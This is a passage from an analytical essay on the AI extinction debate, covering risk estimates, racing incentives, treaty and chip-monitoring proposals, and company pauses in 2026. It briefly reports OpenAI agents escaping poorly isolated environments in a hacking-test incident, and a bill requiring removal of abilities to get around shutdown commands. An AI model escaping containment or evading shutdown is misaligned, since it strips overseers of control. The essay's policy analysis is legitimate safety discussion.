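The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun expects a personal AI assistant to block manipulative messages from other AI systems much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies that with an existential risk there is no second chance. Even if they agreed on $p$, their estimates of $a$ would still differ widely.

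The study's list of common arguments suggests that many optimists and pessimists are not answering each other. Twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people, which is a claim about conditional risk. Ten argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a claim about $p$ and is compatible with the first.

These percentages describe what guests said on one podcast, so they may not hold for AI researchers generally. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the LLMs had to infer. Two people checked the results for only thirty speakers. But Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes. If that is right, experiments on how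 AI behaves and how fast it improves could narrow the dispute, though appeals to the value of human life probably won't.

### Low risk now, high risk later

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that the danger was real. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He considered the risk from existing models low but worried about systems that improve themselves, and he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

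The two judgements are easy to reconcile. Suppose that AI had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone this year, and that the risk doubled every year. The total risk over ten years would be about 10%, with more than half of it in the final year. Someone could accurately call today's systems low-risk and still be very worried about the decade.

The figure caused a public uproar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, as many people learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10% or 20%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Gold objects that people assume such a number from Anthropic's head of alignment science is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

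Gold is right that Hubinger's job title doesn't make 10% a measurement. It would help if people who give such figures also said how they reached them, because the total alone gives critics almost nothing to check. An estimate of 10% could come from an 80% chance of superintelligence and a 12.5% risk if it is built, or from a 20% chance and a 50% risk. Someone with the first pair of beliefs should be most interested in evidence about alignment, while someone with the second should become much less worried if progress stalls.

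Anthropic's formal assessments show a similar contrast between present and future models. In August the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case on experience with earlier models, but lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such experience is decent evidence about a slightly better model but becomes much weaker when the new model is much better, so a low rating for one generation can't simply be applied to the next.

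Outsiders have checked parts of that assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger from AI that does AI research. METR wrote the review as part of its assessment at Anthropic, under the same redaction terms. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

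The outside check on misalignment was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

A threshold for automated research can give a warning even when the models that cross it are fairly harmless, because they may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Anthropic's safety policy describes progress as dramatically accelerated when a company's models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this standard. She thinks it already has. If she is right, the models are raising $p$, and they may also be raising $a$ by leaving people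 less time to notice and correct mistakes before the next generation arrives.

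## Whether superintelligence will be built regardless, and what that belief does

The chances $p$ and $r$ in the formula depend on people's decisions as well as on technology. A method that could produce a superintelligence will produce nothing if nobody uses it. Someone who says that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does is therefore making a claim about what companies and governments will do, and that claim needs its own evidence.

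### Why it is hard to stop alone

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to stop the race to superintelligence, but he describes its causes much as the race's defenders do. Companies hope to replace paid workers and collect a share of the world economy, 1% of which is about $1 trillion a year. Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Each participant believes it would be the best steward of the resulting power.

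A country that stops by itself delays the others very little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI and want a worldwide halt, so their only motive to exaggerate how easily others could take the lead would be to show that a halt has to include everybody.

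The problem gets worse as AI training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. K2's largest model took at most $4\times10^{25}$ operations to train. If that trend continues, someone could train an equally good model with $10^{24}$ operations after about three and a half years, and with $10^{22}$ after seven and a half. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform $10^{22}$ operations in about a week at full speed.

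### How the belief changes a company's choice

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a superintelligence. If it stays out, someone else will build one with probability $q$. The chance of catastrophe is $d_{\text{own}}$ if the company builds first and $d_{\text{rival}}$ if a rival does. Leaving other dangers aside, going first reduces the danger only if

$$d_{\text{own}}<q\,d_{\text{rival}}$$

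Suppose the company puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%. If it is certain that the rival will build, going first cuts the danger from 30% to 20%. If it thinks the rival has only an even chance of building, staying out leaves a danger of 15%, and going first raises it to 20%. The company should switch from staying out to going first when $q$, the probability it gives to the rival building, passes two thirds. A change in its opinion of what others will do is enough to reverse the decision, even if the technology and the company's safety work stay the same.

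Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. His rivals can reason the same way. Three companies might each consider themselves a little safer than the other two. If each expects the others to build, all three will build, and if each trusts the others to stop, all three will stop, so either expectation would prove correct. But only one company can be the safest, so if all three race, at least two do so because they wrongly believe they are.

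The calculation also makes racing look better than it is, because it treats $d_{\text{own}}$ and $d_{\text{rival}}$ as fixed. A new competitor gives everyone a reason to hurry, which probably raises both.

Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it need not arrive soon, and delaying it can be worthwhile, just as people wear seat belts although they will eventually die. A company that delays a dangerous system by ten years gives safety researchers ten more years to work, whoever ends up building it.

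#### Feasible but avoidable

For Yudkowsky and Soares, $d_{\text{own}}$ and $d_{\text{rival}}$ are both close to 100%, so the inequality almost never holds, however high $q$ is. A government that agreed with them would have no reason to race, because it would expect everyone to die whoever won.

Unlike their conditional claim, their campaign depends on superintelligence being both possible and preventable. If superintelligence is impossible, a treaty against it would impose large burdens and prevent nothing. The treaty would fail, and the warning would be useless, if nobody can stop superintelligence from being built.

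These two requirements are in tension, because whatever makes a technology easier to build generally makes it harder to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on superintelligence being hard enough to build that only large, visible projects can succeed. This is roughly true of LLMs now, because their developers need huge data centres, but it becomes less true as costs fall.

### Chips and past restraint

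Aguirre calls superintelligence "far from inevitable", mainly because so few companies can supply the hardware. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and a handful of firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Data centres are also harder to move across borders than software. Aguirre compares computing power to enriched uranium, which is likewise scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

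He also points out that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But he admits that this was their own choice, and that the record of stopping major powers from developing something they badly want "isn't great". So the example shows only that powerful states sometimes forgo a technology they don't much want.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because states did want them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without joining, and North Korea got it after leaving. That is a respectable result for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure.

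The ban on blinding laser weapons is a closer precedent in one respect, since it was aimed at a weapon that armies had not yet widely used. Scher and colleagues note that the ban doesn't try to prevent anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. In their view, all these precedents show that states can agree to such measures, but not that the measures will work.

### A treaty against superintelligence

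Scher and colleagues have drafted the treaty that they think the danger requires. The United States and China would lead it and could each veto decisions. It would limit how many operations anyone may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval and monitoring, with approved techniques only |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |

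People could go on using existing models, but further training of those models would be capped at $10^{23}$ operations, less than the limit for new models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations, so the treaty would forbid training it again from scratch. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

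To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. They could follow sales records, look for unusual electricity use, inspect suspicious sites and protect whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A group that stayed just under this chip limit would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit of $10^{24}$ operations, or about four years at a more realistic half speed.

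Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the monitoring easier to evade. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and use intelligence agencies to check what they work on. If a country persisted, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its projects. The halt might last for decades.

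#### Where the treaty might fail

The worst case for the treaty is a new method that needs little computing power. Byrnes guesses that someone could train brain-like AI with $2\times10^{22}$ operations, which ten H100s could do in 23 days. The draft would require approval for a training run of that size, but it would also let anyone keep ten H100s at home, where inspectors would not know about the run. If he is right, only the treaty's restrictions on research could prevent such a run. Compliance with those is much harder to verify than the location of a data centre, because a researcher can think about an algorithm anywhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not be robust if such a method succeeded.

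Delay would also weaken the treaty. In 2025 they thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. But they warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI may be close to that point.

Critics worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that it could, but think the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Their argument depends on the assumption that someone will otherwise build and control a superintelligence. A person who expects AI to progress slowly would be accepting more surveillance for very little benefit.

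The largest obstacle is that neither the United States nor China currently wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose starting with small steps such as sharing information, and they expect more political will once leaders understand the danger. That is possible, but leaders who understand the danger might also race harder if they think they can control what they build.

### Aguirre's gates

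Aguirre would leave more room for AI. He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (doing the work very well). He wants governments to prevent systems that have all three at or above the highest human level, and to encourage "Tool AI", which can be very capable but must remain under human control. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist is highly intelligent, but it is narrow and runs only when someone uses it.

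His plan has four parts: public accounting of AI's computing power, hard caps on that power, strict legal liability for systems that combine the three properties, and rules that get tougher as the risk rises. The caps would apply to running a system as well as training it, so that no system could run too fast for people to follow.

He would build some of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could require a fresh digital licence every so often and stop working without one. It could also prove roughly where it is. An inspector's computer sends it a message, the chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it, and the computer measures the delay $t$. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can't be further away than

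$$\frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within two thousandths of a second puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A chip can make itself look further away by answering slowly, but it can't make itself look closer. Phone makers already use similar security hardware to lock stolen phones.

However, the line between a tool and an autonomous system is hard to enforce. Someone could make a legal tool autonomous by adding an ordinary program, as with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's language agents. Aguirre's plan would therefore depend mostly on its caps on computing power, and he admits that better algorithms could force governments to lower those caps or make them useless.

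Aguirre rejects the idea that a careful company should build superintelligence first because, he says, a person in charge of one would be like a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's rules required everyone to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not follow what was going on. The comparison assumes that a superintelligence would not want to help, since a company whose staff cared about ferns could look after one very well. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can make a superintelligence care about people in that way, which is the alignment question.

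### Does the belief help to bring it about?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks talk of inevitability is part of the problem. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, calls it "the manufacture of inevitability". He argues that investors fund companies because superintelligence seems near, researchers join those companies because they think the future is being built there, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own industry. AI then improves faster, which seems to confirm the prediction, while other kinds of AI research go short of funds.

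The belief also makes caution look irresponsible, because if a less careful company is about to build the same thing, O'Sullivan writes, "speed becomes safety". He thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them.

The case of the three companies shows how this could happen without dishonesty, because companies that expect a race have a reason to start one. But a prophecy can fulfil itself only if people can do what it predicts. Investors believed in flying cars for decades, but did not get them into ordinary use. So O'Sullivan explains well why so many people are trying to build superintelligence, but the explanation doesn't show whether they will succeed.

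O'Sullivan also argues that warnings about superintelligence serve the companies, because they distract people from present harms, such as the software that sets the pace for warehouse workers, and make the companies seem indispensable. This argument fits an executive who warns of extinction while raising billions, but it fits MIRI badly, since MIRI wants governments to shut down the race. The warnings could also serve the companies and still be true. O'Sullivan suggests that international agreements could limit the most dangerous AI research, which is fairly close to what Scher and colleagues want.

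#### Recklessness in the laboratories

Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this attitude for the Hugging Face attack. In his view, OpenAI took a fairly common kind of agent, removed its restrictions and released many copies into poorly isolated environments because it wanted quick progress on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will finish the course without crashing.

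If Newport is right, belief in superintelligence can be dangerous even if superintelligence is impossible. His evidence comes mostly from his conversations with people connected to the companies. He notes that OpenAI may also have wanted an impressive score because it was interested in selling shares to the public. A company that cared only about money might have run the same experiment. Separating the two explanations would require a company with similar agents and commercial pressure but no interest in superintelligence, and none of the leading laboratories fits that description.

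Newport wants someone to intervene, and he doesn't think this would give China the lead, because other kinds of AI research could continue. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the companies need outside restraint, though he considers superintelligence a fairy tale and Yudkowsky thinks they might build it.

### The laboratories' answer

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that Anthropic is simply trying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. In the terms used above, he hopes to lower $d_{\text{rival}}$ as well as $d_{\text{own}}$.

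Amodei accepts that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and drawing others into both. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are badly inadequate, especially as Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place.

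Amodei's claim that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it is almost impossible to check, because nobody can observe the world without it. His story about recruits is plausible and describes a real pressure on other companies. But for his claim to hold, the benefit of that pressure would have to outweigh the harm from the extra speed that a strong competitor adds, and he estimates neither.

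Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, defend competition more directly. In the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Altman had said in September that pacing AI does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

But the same OpenAI post, published on 30 November 2026, says the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. This is hard to reconcile with the view that superintelligence is inevitable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on limits to AI's abilities relative to people's, and to pass each limit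 only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text. Shared limits would keep a cautious company from falling behind, so they are the right kind of answer to the problem of the three companies. But OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Without those details, a company that doubts its rivals has no new reason to trust them.

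### The pauses of 2026

If competition really made restraint impossible, no leading company would ever stop. Two did in 2026, for short periods.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and testing of the most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security improvements made after the first attack had proved insufficient. During this pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any leading-edge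 reinforcement learning before continuing it.

OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That may be true, but the pause followed a second escape in three months, when continuing would also have hurt the company. An eleven-day pause is weak evidence that a company would give up its lead.

Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

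Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and their AI systems can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the delayed model will benefit from whatever they find.

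The forecasters expect more from a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay before AI can do all AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
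| 60 to 90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait can cause a delay longer than the wait itself because it applies again to each generation. All these figures come from the group's own model of AI progress and are very uncertain. Lifland thinks two or three days is slightly too low. But even if the figure were five times as high, Anthropic would have given up six weeks of pretraining to postpone the danger by about two weeks.

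The delay could still be useful. Its stated purpose was to make one model safer, and six weeks of security work could do that even if dangerous capabilities arrive just as soon. But it also shows how little a single company can do to change when those capabilities arrive, as people who believe in inevitability would predict. A long halt by several companies at once would be harder for them to explain, but nobody has tried one.

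Lifland would try to find out whether superintelligence is inevitable. He thinks AI development needs to slow down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow, so he wants a pause followed by serious negotiations. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. This seems more sensible than assuming the answer, although failed negotiations would use up part of the lead.

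### A ban in one country

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would replace voluntary pauses with law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command, and the destruction of any existing superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

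Because the bill counts human-level AI as superintelligence, people would argue about which systems it covers. One lawyer could argue that the models now proving famous theorems already qualify, and another could answer that the same models are no better than chance at judging research proposals. This would make the ban harder to enforce than a limit on computing operations, which inspectors can count.

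Scher and colleagues' six-month figure would also apply to an American law on its own. To address this, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere. It has not become law. In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

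Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Employees who think someone else would do their work if they quit can consistently stay in their jobs and ask Congress to ban the work, because a ban would also apply to whoever might replace them.
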